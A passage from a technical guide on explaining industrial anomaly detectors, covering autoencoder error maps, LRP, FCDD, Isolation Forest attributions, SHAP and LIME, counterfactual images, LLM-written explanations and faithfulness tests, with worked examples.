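where $r$ is the reconstruction, so each term can serve as that feature's share. For an image, the terms form a map of where the reconstruction failed. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses the same idea for sensors. If the total error exceeds a threshold, the software finds the sensors with large individual errors and looks up in a table which part of the cooling system they belong to.

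The map accounts for the score exactly, but it can still highlight the wrong inputs because every reconstructed value depends on the whole input. Suppose two temperature sensors on a pipe normally agree, and an autoencoder has learned to store only their average. One sensor breaks and reads 10 while the other correctly reads 0. The autoencoder reconstructs both as 5, so each has a squared error of 25, and the map attributes half the score to the working sensor. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) addresses this by picking the features with the largest errors and using SHAP, a general attribution method, to find which inputs caused each error.

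Autoencoders also tend to produce blurry reconstructions, so sharp edges and fine textures on a good part appear as errors. *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization* (2020) describes a remedy that works with an already trained autoencoder. The method changes the input image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error, concentrating on the pixels with the largest errors. It then compares the original image with the changed one rather than with a reconstruction. This gives a cleaner map because most of the normal fine detail survives the changes.

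Some normal inputs are also harder to reconstruct than others. *ARES* (2022) found that, for handwritten digits, an input's error tends to match the errors of similar training examples. An error of 0.1 would be suspicious if similar examples had errors of 0.02, but ordinary if they had errors of 0.06. It may likewise help to compare an error map with maps from similar defect-free parts before drawing conclusions from a bright area.

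The reconstruction can also be so far from any normal input that the differences mean little. In the 2020 study, an autoencoder reconstructed a large contamination in a bottle more easily than some normal patterns near the bottle's edge, so the error map highlighted the edge. LRP does not solve these problems, because its rule for autoencoders treats the reconstruction as fixed and so produces the same error map.

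### Passing the score through a deep one-class network

A deep one-class detector measures the distance between the network's output and a centre, so each term in that distance corresponds to a learned feature with no obvious meaning. LRP has to propagate these terms back through the network to the pixels.

The 2020 paper first adds a final linear layer that rescales the outputs and moves the centre to zero. The score is then $\sum_k a_k^2$, where $a_k$ is output $k$, and each output receives $R_k = a_k^2$. At every earlier layer, unit $j$ receives a share from each unit $k$ that it feeds:

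$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \eta\, w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{l} a_l\,(w_{lk} + \eta\, w_{lk}^+)}\; R_k$$

Here $w_{jk}$ is the connection's weight, $w_{jk}^+$ is the same weight with negative values replaced by zero, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. The paper calls this parameter $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the bandwidth. For the added linear layer, $\eta$ is zero.

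Suppose one input contributes $+3$ to a unit and another contributes $-1$, so the unit's output is 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4. With $\eta = 0$, the inputs receive $6$ and $-2$. With $\eta = 1$, they receive $4.8$ and $-0.8$, and with a very large $\eta$, they receive approximately 4 and 0. The total is 4 each time.

The parameter $\eta$ matters most when contributions nearly cancel. If they were $+100$ and $-99$, the plain rule would multiply the relevance by $100$ and $-99$, and the heatmap would consist mostly of large values of opposite sign. A larger $\eta$ gives steadier maps but suppresses evidence that made the input look more normal. Unlike the shares from a distance-based detector, these shares can be negative, and their size depends partly on the engineer's choice of $\eta$.

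PatchCore could use the same approach, although the 2024 paper gives propagation rules only for D2Neighbors. PatchCore's basic score equals the distance of a single patch, so the whole score would go to that patch, and LRP could then propagate it through the pretrained network to the pixels. The resulting map would leave out every other unusual patch, even one that scored almost as high.

### Detectors designed to be interpretable

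Another approach is to build a detector whose score is already a sum over places in the image. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) introduces Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a deep one-class network of this kind made only of convolutional and pooling layers. Each output value depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field, and the outputs keep the same arrangement as those regions.

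The network turns an image $X$ into a small grid of numbers $\phi(X)$. A smooth function then makes every number positive:

$$A(X) = \sqrt{\phi(X)^2 + 1} - 1$$

This grid is the heatmap, and the anomaly score is the sum of its values. Training uses both normal images ($y = 0$) and anomalous ones ($y = 1$). If $m_i$ is the average value of image $i$'s heatmap, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[(1 - y_i)\, m_i - y_i \log\left(1 - e^{-m_i}\right)\right]$$

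The first term pushes the heatmaps of normal images towards zero, and the second pushes those of anomalous images up.

The anomalous images need not show real faults. For everyday photographs, Liznerski and colleagues used unrelated pictures from other collections. Those would teach the network little about scratches and dents, so for industrial parts they pasted coloured blobs onto normal images. The choice of images influences what the network bases its decisions on, because it learns to tell normal images from those particular anomalies. A team that uses FCDD should check whether it responds to faults that look nothing like coloured blobs.

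Restricting the architecture reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, FCDD reached an average AUROC of 0.95, against 0.96 for a similar detector without the restriction. On 30 ImageNet categories, the figures were 0.94 and 0.97.

The size of the receptive field affects the heatmap more than it affects detection. When Liznerski and colleagues enlarged it from about a sixteenth of an industrial image to the whole image, the AUROC for identifying defective pixels fell from 0.88 to 0.75. A grid value that depends on the entire image gives almost no information about location. On CIFAR-10, similar changes barely affected detection.

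After the network has finished, the software enlarges its small output grid into a full-size heatmap by spreading each value over its receptive field as a soft, round spot. Widening the spots raised the pixel AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92, although the detector stayed the same. Liznerski and colleagues also chose the colour contrast separately for different figures, sometimes scaling one image by its own values and sometimes scaling a whole set together. When an image is scaled by its own values, even a part with no defects has a bright red area somewhere. Anyone comparing heatmaps should therefore use one colour scale for all of them.

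More recent designs make other parts of the detector interpretable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, start from a deep one-class model that encloses normal data in a sphere. Developers usually set the sphere's centre $c$ and radius $r$ by rules of thumb. If the centre has length 1, then

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 - r^2 = \|\phi(x)\|^2 + w^\top \phi(x) + b, \quad \text{with } w = -2c \text{ and } b = 1 - r^2$$

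so $w$ and $b$ can be the weights of the network's last layer. Training then learns the sphere along with everything else, and an engineer can read its centre and radius from the finished network. The training also requires some labelled anomalies. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues included a random 10% of them.

This design shows where the boundary lies among the learned features, and an engineer can plot it if the network has only two outputs. It does not show which pixels caused an input to fall outside the sphere. A detector can have an interpretable boundary and still respond to camera noise, so an engineer would also need LRP or a similar method to check for this.

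### Paths through an Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest has no distances to divide, so explanation methods look at which features its random cuts used.

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, propose a method for the whole forest and another, Local-DIFFI, for a single input. Local-DIFFI follows the input down each tree. If the input reaches the end of its path after $h$ cuts, and the tree allows at most $h_{\max}$, the feature used in each cut receives

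$$\frac{1}{h} - \frac{1}{h_{\max}}$$

Shorter paths therefore get more weight, and a path of the maximum length gets none. The method then divides each feature's total by the number of times it appeared on the paths. Otherwise, a feature could seem important just because it was randomly chosen often.

Take two trees with a maximum of 8 cuts. The first isolates the input after cuts on features A and B, and each cut adds $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{8} = 0.375$. The second isolates it after cuts on B, C, C and B, and each adds $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{8} = 0.125$. The importances are then:

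- A: 0.375 from one cut, or 0.375
- B: 0.625 from three cuts, or about 0.21
- C: 0.25 from two cuts, or 0.125

All cuts on the same path receive equal credit, even if one isolated the input and another barely separated anything. Averaging over many trees (100 in the paper's experiments) reduces this problem.

DIFFI, the version for the whole forest, does weight each cut by how well it isolates points. The weight is 1 if the cut isolates a single point, 0.5 if it splits the data evenly, and 0 if all the data end up on one side. For each feature, DIFFI divides these weights by path length and adds them up separately for the training points that each tree labels anomalous and those it labels normal. It then corrects for how often the feature appears and divides the anomalous total by the normal one. A feature is important if it isolates anomalies quickly but does little to isolate normal points.

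The Extended Isolation Forest replaces the usual single-feature cuts with slanted ones that combine features. Each cut has a random direction $n$ and passes through a random point $p$, and an input $x$ goes to one side if $(x - p)^\top n < 0$ (*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, 2026). Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues introduced ExIFFI to explain any isolation forest of this kind in *Enhancing Interpretability and Generalizability in Extended Isolation Forests* (2024). ExIFFI credits each feature by how much it contributes to a cut's direction, and gives more weight to cuts that put the input on the side with fewer points (*Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest*, 2025).

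*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) weights each cut by the number of training points before the cut divided by the number on the input's side after it. Suppose a cut divides 100 points into groups of 5 and 95. The weight is 20 if the input joins the 5, and about 1.05 if it joins the 95. If the cut's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the input joins the smaller group, the two features receive 12 and 16. In an ordinary Isolation Forest, each cut uses a single feature, which would receive all 20.

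DIFFI and ExIFFI rank features by how much each helped to isolate the input. A user can scale these importances to add up to 100%, but a feature's 40% is then its share of the credit for isolating the input, not of the anomaly score. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs* criticises such methods for giving no information about the values and ranges of normal and anomalous points, so an engineer may learn that pressure mattered but not whether it was too high or too low.

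### Splitting the score by frequency

Pixel maps are a poor way to detect some nuisance factors. Sensor noise adds a little to the score at every pixel, which looks like a faint haze over the whole image, and a slight change in brightness can look the same. The two differ in frequency, since a brightness change varies slowly or not at all across the image, while noise varies from pixel to pixel.

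The remedy is a virtual layer. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for signals such as sound. The layer converts the input into a more meaningful form and immediately converts it back, so the detector receives the same input as before and needs no retraining. LRP can then stop at the converted form and divide the score there.

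For images, the 2024 paper uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns $v_1, v_2, \dots$, from uniform brightness to the finest checkerboard. The patterns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so

$$\sum_k v_k v_k^\top = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing when it multiplies an image. Inserting it into a squared distance gives

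$$\|x - x_j\|^2 = (x - x_j)^\top \left(\sum_k v_k v_k^\top\right)(x - x_j) = \sum_k \left(v_k^\top (x - x_j)\right)^2$$

The distance is the same number as before, but it is now a sum over frequencies. The squared-distance rule therefore works as it did for pixels:

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{\left(v_k^\top (x - x_j)\right)^2}{d_j}\, R_j$$

If the two features in the worked example are neighbouring pixels, the patterns are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the overall brightness, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the contrast between the pixels. The squared distance of 10 splits into 8 for brightness and 2 for contrast, and the 4 splits into 2 and 2. With the same weights as before, brightness accounts for 2.72 of the score and contrast for 2.57, or 51% and 49%. When the same score was divided by pixel, almost all of it went to the second pixel. Both results are correct because one divides the score between patterns and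 the other between pixels.

Combining the two divisions shows which frequencies matter at which pixels. If $\delta = x - x_j$, pixel $i$ and frequency $k$ together account for $\delta_i\, v_{ki}\, (v_k^\top \delta)$ of the squared distance. Summing over frequencies gives the pixel's share, and summing over pixels gives the frequency's share. Individual entries can be negative. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would have about 2.5 billion entries per colour channel, so grouping the frequencies into a few bands and drawing a pixel map for each is more practical. The 2024 paper did this and found that a D2Neighbors detector's response to irrelevant background pixels came mostly from high frequencies.

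Virtual layers also work for neural networks. Write the input as $x_i = \sum_k y_k v_{ki}$, where $y_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. If LRP has already given each input value a share $R_i$, one more step gives

$$R_k = \sum_i \frac{y_k v_{ki}}{x_i}\, R_i$$

For each $i$, the fractions add up to 1 over all $k$, so the total relevance stays the same. The step takes very little computation because it starts from shares that LRP has already computed. A small constant prevents division by zero.

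Vielhaben and colleagues demonstrate the benefit of tracing relevance to frequencies, using a network that classifies voices as male or female. Relevance assigned to points in time was spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of a recording and revealed no strategy, but relevance assigned to frequencies was concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz and at the harmonics above, which is typical of female voices. An engineer could use the same method to check whether a detector of machine vibrations responds to a bearing's fault frequency or to the hum of the power supply.

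If the frequencies change over time, the transform can work on short windows of the signal. Windows with sharp edges separate neighbouring frequencies well but can hide a weak frequency far from a strong one. Smoother windows make the weak frequency easier to see but blur neighbouring frequencies together. Overlapping windows make it impossible to assign an exact relevance to each moment, although the total is still correct.

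The idea also applies to methods other than LRP. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual input. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends this method to the frequency domain and shows that, for the Fourier transform, the result is equivalent to a virtual layer. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) adds a virtual layer to a network that takes raw sound waves, so that relevance can be expressed in both time and frequency.

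A virtual layer reveals that a detector relies on the wrong feature only if the chosen transform concentrates that feature in a few components. A frequency transform suits noise, blur and image resizing, but it is a poor choice for a supplier's stamp, which is easy to see in pixels and spread across many frequencies.

### Choosing a method

The type of detector largely determines the choice:

| Method | Detectors covered | Access needed | Cost per input | Divides the score itself? |
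|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP rules for distances | KDE, D2Neighbors, one-class SVM | Stored examples, their weights and the bandwidth | About the same as scoring | Yes |
| Error map | Autoencoders | The reconstruction | Almost none | Yes, but can blame the wrong feature |
| LRP through a network | Deep one-class | All weights and unit outputs | One backward pass | Yes |
| FCDD | Only FCDD | Training a new detector, with real or artificial anomalies | Almost none | Yes, by image region |
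| Local-DIFFI | Isolation Forest | The trees | About 0.02 seconds in tests | No |
| ExIFFI | Ordinary and extended Isolation Forest | The trees and the number of training points at each cut | One pass through the trees | No |
| Virtual layer | Any detector with a suitable attribution method | Same as that method | One extra step | Yes, if that method does |

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. For D2Neighbors with 200 stored colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, LRP needs about 30 million squared differences, which the detector already computes for its score. Carletti and colleagues found that Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per input on artificial data, compared with 0.221 seconds for SHAP. Both are fast enough for an engineer examining a few hundred alarms, but the difference could matter on a production line that needs an explanation for every part.

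Access is more often the problem. A KDE detector contains its training images, so explaining it means handling them, which may be difficult if they are confidential. A one-class SVM needs only some of its training images, both for scoring and for LRP. A company that buys a detector may receive only the final score, in which case none of these methods will work unless the supplier applies them or provides the detector's internals. Buyers who need attributions should therefore require one of these in the purchase contract.

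## Explaining a detector without access to its internals

A buyer who can only submit images to a closed product and read the anomaly scores can still learn a good deal about what the detector responds to by changing an image and seeing how the score changes. This requires the actual scores, because most small changes don't alter an "alarm" or "no alarm" verdict. If the product reports only verdicts, the buyer should ask for the scores. The buyer should also ask for permission to submit many thousands of images.

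### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. To explain a detector, treat the features as the players and the anomaly score as the winnings. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, give the share of feature $i$ among $n$ features as

$$R_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

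The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when feature $i$ is added. The shares add up to $s(x) - v(\varnothing)$, the score minus what it would be with no features known.

A detector cannot score an image with a piece missing. SHAP, the usual software for estimating Shapley values, fills in the missing parts with values from background data, typically a sample of normal inputs, and averages the resulting scores.

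The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so a version called Kernel SHAP samples some of them and fits the shares by weighted least squares. For $n$ features, Takeishi and Kawahara sampled $2n + 2{,}048$ sets, the number the software recommends. An assessor might group a photograph's pixels into 100 regions, which would require 2,248 sets. With eight background images, explaining one photograph takes nearly 18,000 scores, or half an hour at a tenth of a second each.

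### How the background changes the answer

Recall the autoencoder that stores only the average of two temperature sensors on a pipe. Its score is $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, which is 50 when the broken sensor 1 reads 10 and sensor 2 correctly reads 0. Suppose the background is a single normal pair of readings, either (0, 0) from a cold pipe or (10, 10) from a hot one:

| Known readings | Score with cold background | Score with hot background |
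|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 only | 50 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 only | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

With the cold background, sensor 1 raises the score by 50 whether it joins first or second, so it receives all 50 and sensor 2 receives nothing. With the hot background, the working sensor receives all 50. If the background contains both pairs, each sensor receives 25. This is because the SHAP values for a set of background points are the average of the values for the individual points, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves.

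Each calculation is correct, but Shapley values explain how an input differs from the chosen background. Only someone who knows that the pipe is cold can tell which comparison identifies the broken sensor.

The choice of background also matters on real data. Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature of a normal record and checked how highly Kernel SHAP ranked it. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For one type of density-based detector on the Musk dataset, the score was 0.25 when the background was eight cluster centres from the training data and 0.84 when it was the record's eight nearest training examples. On the Lympho dataset, the same change of background lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.09.

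Takeishi and Kawahara propose a method that needs no background data. It fills in the missing features with nearby values that make the score as low as possible. In the pipe example, either reading alone could belong to a normal pair, so the method assigns 25 to each sensor. This is reasonable if nobody knows the pipe's true temperature. However, the search for low scores uses the score's slopes, which an assessor without access to the detector's internals would have to estimate with extra queries.

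Kernel SHAP can also give different explanations for the same input when its background data is chosen at random. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) instead picked background records similar to each anomaly, giving more weight to important features. This reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average. Repeatable explanations can still be wrong, because an explanation computed against a background of hot-pipe readings attributes the anomaly to the working sensor every time.

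A closely matched background can also hide a nuisance factor. If all the background photographs were taken under the same dim lamp as the flagged one, replacing its pixels with theirs never changes the lighting, so the explanation attributes almost none of the score to lighting, however strongly the detector responds to it. To test for an effect of lighting, an assessor also needs background images taken under other lamps.

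For the same reason, a buyer should not accept a supplier's SHAP report without the background data. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work in which manipulated or heavily skewed background data substantially distorted the explanations. It also warns that filling gaps with values from other records can create unrealistic combinations. In the pipe example, SHAP scored the pair (10, 0), which no healthy pipe produces. Photographs mixed in this way can contain edges that no real part has, and the detector may respond to those edges.

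### SHAP on an autoencoder's errors

If a product also returns its reconstruction, an assessor can apply Kernel SHAP to the worst reconstructed values, as in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*. Inputs that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value contribute to the anomaly, and those that pushed it towards the true value offset the anomaly.

The paper illustrates this with an invented prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount. The patient's age of 30, good health and previous prescription five days earlier all lower the reconstructed amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident raises it, which suggests that the prescription may be legitimate.

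The researchers tested the method on 5,000 artificial anomalies whose causes they knew. In seven cases it missed one feature, and a larger background set corrected all seven. This was an easy test because the data had only six features, related by simple sums. The researchers also applied SHAP directly to the total error. In most cases the top features were those with the largest individual errors, which an ordinary error map already shows.

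### Local linear approximation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no background data. It generates perhaps 1,000 random variations of the input, gets a score for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results:

$$s(x) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ shows how quickly the score rises with feature $i$ near this input. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short. For the two sensors, the coefficients are about 10 and −10, so lowering the first reading or raising the second would reduce the score.

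Like any method based on slopes, LIME can miss the reason for a high score. It would give a temperature halfway between two normal clusters a coefficient of about zero, because the score peaks there. The result also depends on how far the variations spread, since a line fitted over a wide area averages out bends in the score.

### Does the attribution explain the anomaly?

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, argue that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients do not explain anomalies. They show this for regression, where a model predicts a measured quantity $y$, such as a building's electricity use, from inputs $x$, such as the weather and the time of day. An anomaly is a large gap between the measured $y$ and the prediction $f(x)$. The user can query the model but cannot see its internals or its training data.

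If LIME or SHAP is applied to the gap $f(x) - y$ between prediction and measurement, the attribution is the same whatever the measurement was, even if it matched the prediction perfectly. Both methods vary $x$ while $y$ stays fixed, so subtracting $y$ shifts every value by the same amount. LIME's constant $\beta_0$ absorbs this shift, leaving the other coefficients unchanged, and the shift cancels in every difference $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ used to compute Shapley values. Idé and Abe call such methods deviation-agnostic.

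They give an example in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), with the model $f(x) = 2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ and the input $x = (0.5, 0)$. The prediction is 0. Three possible measurements give these results:

| Measured $y$ | LIME | Shapley values | Change in $x_1$ that would make $f(x) = y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-2\pi, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $-1/6$ |
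| 0 (no anomaly) | $(-2\pi, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| −1 | $(-2\pi, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $+1/6$ |

Only the last column distinguishes the three cases.

The proof requires a signed gap, $f(x) - y$. If the anomaly score is the squared gap, $(f(x) - y)^2$, its slope in $x_1$ is $4\pi$, 0 and $-4\pi$ for the three measurements, so LIME would distinguish them. An unsupervised detector usually has no separate $y$, and a user would apply LIME or SHAP to the anomaly score itself. The objection does not cover that case, and Idé and Abe limit their claim to regression.

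Some systems flag large forecasting errors but explain the forecast instead of the error. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, for instance, define their SHAP values as contributions to the predicted energy use. Applying SHAP to an autoencoder's reconstructed values has a similar weakness, because the size of each input's share describes the reconstruction, and the error only determines whether the input counts as contributing or offsetting. An assessor should therefore ask which number a supplier's attribution divides among the inputs.

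### Finding the correction that removes the anomaly

Idé and Abe's alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would make the measurement unsurprising. For a single case it minimises

$$\frac{\bigl(y - f(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term rewards closing the gap, measured relative to $\sigma$, the usual size of the model's errors. The $\lambda$ term keeps the correction small, and the $\nu$ term sets unimportant corrections to zero. The software estimates the model's slopes from small random changes to each input, then adjusts $\delta$ in steps until $\delta$ converges.

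Each $\delta_i$ is a change in an input, so a user can interpret it directly. In a diabetes dataset, the most anomalous patient's disease had progressed unusually little. Likelihood compensation gave body-mass index a large negative correction, meaning the index was too high for such slow progression. LIME and Shapley values also ranked body-mass index among the top features, but gave it a positive sign.

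That pattern was common when Idé and Abe compared the methods on the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets. On average, LIME shared 80–100% of its top features with likelihood compensation, and Shapley values shared 67–80%. The signs agreed less reliably, and LIME matched only 48% of them on one dataset. These figures measure agreement between methods and cannot show which one is right, but they suggest that the objection affects the direction of an explanation more than the choice of features.

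Generative perturbation analysis adds a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that corrections are probably near zero, then calculates how plausible each one is given the measurement. For each feature, it draws a curve of plausible corrections while holding the other features at their best values. A narrow curve means that the data determine the correction well, while a broad one around zero suggests that the feature barely affects the prediction. Because the other features stay fixed, the curves can look too narrow when two features could compensate for each other.

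Both methods also assume that $y$ is roughly correct. If the electricity meter has failed, they will compute corrections to the weather data instead. Idé and Abe argue that no attribution method could solve the problem in that case.

### Counterfactual images

The same idea works without a separate measurement. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an anomalous input that would make the detector accept it as normal.

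Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, did this for images by training a neural network called a generator. The generator receives an anomalous image, a target score and a number that selects one of several kinds of change. Its training has several goals:

- The new image should get the target score from the detector.
- A second network should be unable to tell it from a real image.
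- The generator should be able to turn it back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.
- A third network should be able to tell which kind of change produced it, so that the kinds stay distinct.

In one test, the normal images were red digits of any shape and the digit 1 in any colour. A green 7 was anomalous because it was neither red nor a 1. A heatmap highlighted the 7's horizontal bar but could not show that the colour mattered. The counterfactuals were a green 1 and a red 7, both normal, which showed that both its shape and its colour made the green 7 anomalous.

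Counterfactuals also exposed a detector that relied on a narrow cue. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal digits from anomalies, using only blue anomalies as examples. Its AUROC on all anomalies was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained with unrelated images as its examples of anomalies. The classifier's counterfactuals looked roughly like normal digits for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggested that it had learned to detect blue.

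The method worked least well on the deep one-class network, the only detector trained without example anomalies. Some of its counterfactuals were little more than copies of the anomalous image. The detector was also poor, with an AUROC of only 55% on small everyday photographs. Liznerski and colleagues left subtle defects to future work, so their study provides no evidence about scratches or hairline cracks.

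The method works with any detector that outputs a numerical score, but training the generator in the usual way requires the gradients of that score, which a closed product does not provide. An assessor would have to estimate them from a very large number of queries or train a substitute detector, which might respond to different features.

### When a counterfactual misleads

A detector may accept an image that looks nothing like a normal one. Liznerski and colleagues measured how far their counterfactuals were from real normal images, as a percentage of the original anomalies' distance. For one detector on everyday photographs, the average was 300%. Yet this detector scored the counterfactuals about the same as real normal images, with an AUROC of 49.9% for separating the two.

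Such an image shows a change that lowers the detector's score. It doesn't show what normal parts look like, or that the same change could happen in use. Suppose a faint checkerboard pattern makes a detector accept a cracked brake disc. The finding is urgent if resizing the image could produce that pattern. If no camera or image-processing software could produce it, the finding matters for deliberate attacks but has little relevance to ordinary inspection.

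Realistic counterfactuals can mislead too. A detector might flag cracked discs only because their photographs are noisier. A generator trained to produce realistic images may both smooth the noise and repair the crack, and an engineer would naturally attribute the lower anomaly score to the repaired crack. The assessor should make each change separately and run the detector on both images. If the score falls when only the noise is smoothed and stays high when only the crack is repaired, the detector is relying on noise.

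The smallest change that makes a reading normal also may not identify the cause of the anomaly. Suppose two sensors on a pipe give the faulty readings (10, 0) when the true temperature is 0. Changing them to (0, 0), (5, 5) or (10, 10) makes them normal, and the total change is 10 in each case, but only (0, 0) restores the true temperature.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn numbers into a readable explanation of an alarm, but the few measurements of their accuracy are not reassuring. *SmartBench* (2026) tested them on 200 anomalies in smart homes, half of which could be recognised only from context. Another language model compared each explanation with one written by a person. For anomalies that needed no context, most models gave reasonable explanations in fewer than 70% of cases, and the best two, Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5, reached 74% and 72%. For anomalies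 that needed context, even the best model's average score was below the level the researchers considered acceptable. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

These figures measure whether a model can identify what is wrong in a house, not whether it can explain why a separate detector raised an alarm. A language model that sees only a photograph of a cracked disc will probably mention the crack, even if the detector responded to noise. Its explanation would describe the disc correctly but give the wrong reason for the alarm, which makes a Clever Hans effect harder to notice.

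Some designs give the language model more information. *AXIS* (2025) supplies it with numerical hints and information about each time step of a sensor recording, and reports good explanations on a benchmark made mostly of artificial data. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) separates the tasks more fully, with detectors deciding what kind of fault has occurred and the language model only putting their evidence into words. Software checks the text against six rules and uses a fixed template instead when necessary. The study compared four models with the detectors on 260 incidents, and its author rated 50 of the explanations that passed the checks.

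Such checks can stop a language model from adding unsupported claims, but the text will still be wrong if the attribution behind it is wrong. In the pipe example with a hot background, a language model could report the SHAP result accurately and still lead the engineer to replace the working sensor. An assessor should therefore keep the underlying numbers next to the text, and can test whether the text follows them by swapping the shares of two features and checking that the explanation changes to match.

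## Testing whether an explanation matches the detector's behaviour

Different attribution methods can give different explanations for the same anomaly score, and so can a single method run with different settings or background data. A team therefore has to test an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the detector's behaviour when the input changes.

Looking at a heatmap does not show whether it matches the detector's behaviour. Suppose a detector flags cracked brake discs only because their photographs are noisier than usual, and an engineer explains it with a faulty method that highlights sharp edges in any image. The heatmap will highlight the crack, as the engineer expects, and the engineer will probably conclude that the detector works. But the method would produce the same heatmap for an untrained detector. A faithful heatmap would show a faint haze over the whole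 image, which the engineer might well reject as a bad explanation.

Many evaluations measure this kind of agreement with people. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 4,327 normal recordings of an industrial wood planer. Human annotators marked the seconds with audible faults in 46 other recordings, and an F-score measured how well the peaks of each explanation matched them. The best explanation scored 0.55 for a standard autoencoder and 0.63 for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of the sound's spectrogram. These scores matter to a mechanic who wants to find the fault, but a faithful explanation would score low if the autoencoder responded to background hum.

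### Removing and restoring the highlighted features

A more direct test changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how the score responds:

1. Rank the features of a flagged input by their shares of the score.
2. Replace the top few with normal values and score the input again.
3. Replace more features in order of rank, recording the score each time, until none of the original values remain.
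4. Restore the original values in the same order and record how quickly the score returns.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with features in random order.

If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall and return much faster than it does with the random order.

Comparing against randomly chosen features matters because the raw change in score is hard to judge on its own. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, replacing the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest, out of 376, changed an Isolation Forest's score by only about 3.5%. But replacing the single top feature changed the score 24 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing the top twenty changed it 12 times as much as replacing twenty random ones. Isolation Forest scores also tend to lie in a narrow range, so a 3.5% change may be enough to cancel an alarm. A team could measure the average change and also count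 how many alarms the replacement cancels.

The same study repeated the test on four later batches of payment transactions. The effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1% between the first batch and the last, although the feature rankings stayed fairly similar. The study also retrained the detector on newer data, and the original detector's explanations had only 72–77% as much effect on the new detector's scores as fresh explanations did. These results come from one dataset and one type of detector, but they are a good reason to repeat the test after retraining.

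Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, applied a removal test to the sounds of 14 types of machine, with 200 test recordings of each. They divided the frequencies up to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands, set one band at a time to zero and measured the change in the anomaly score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the relevance that each explanation method had assigned to the bands:

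| Method | Overall | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.88 | 0.53 (toy drone) | 0.98 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | −0.25 (toy train) | 0.92 (toy car) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 (valve) | 0.95 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.40 | 0.09 (band saw) | 0.75 (valve) |

Occlusion covers small patches of the input and measures how the output changes, which is almost what the test does. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity favours occlusion. The other three methods use the network's gradients, and their results vary so much between machines that a team cannot assume a method that worked on one machine will work on another.

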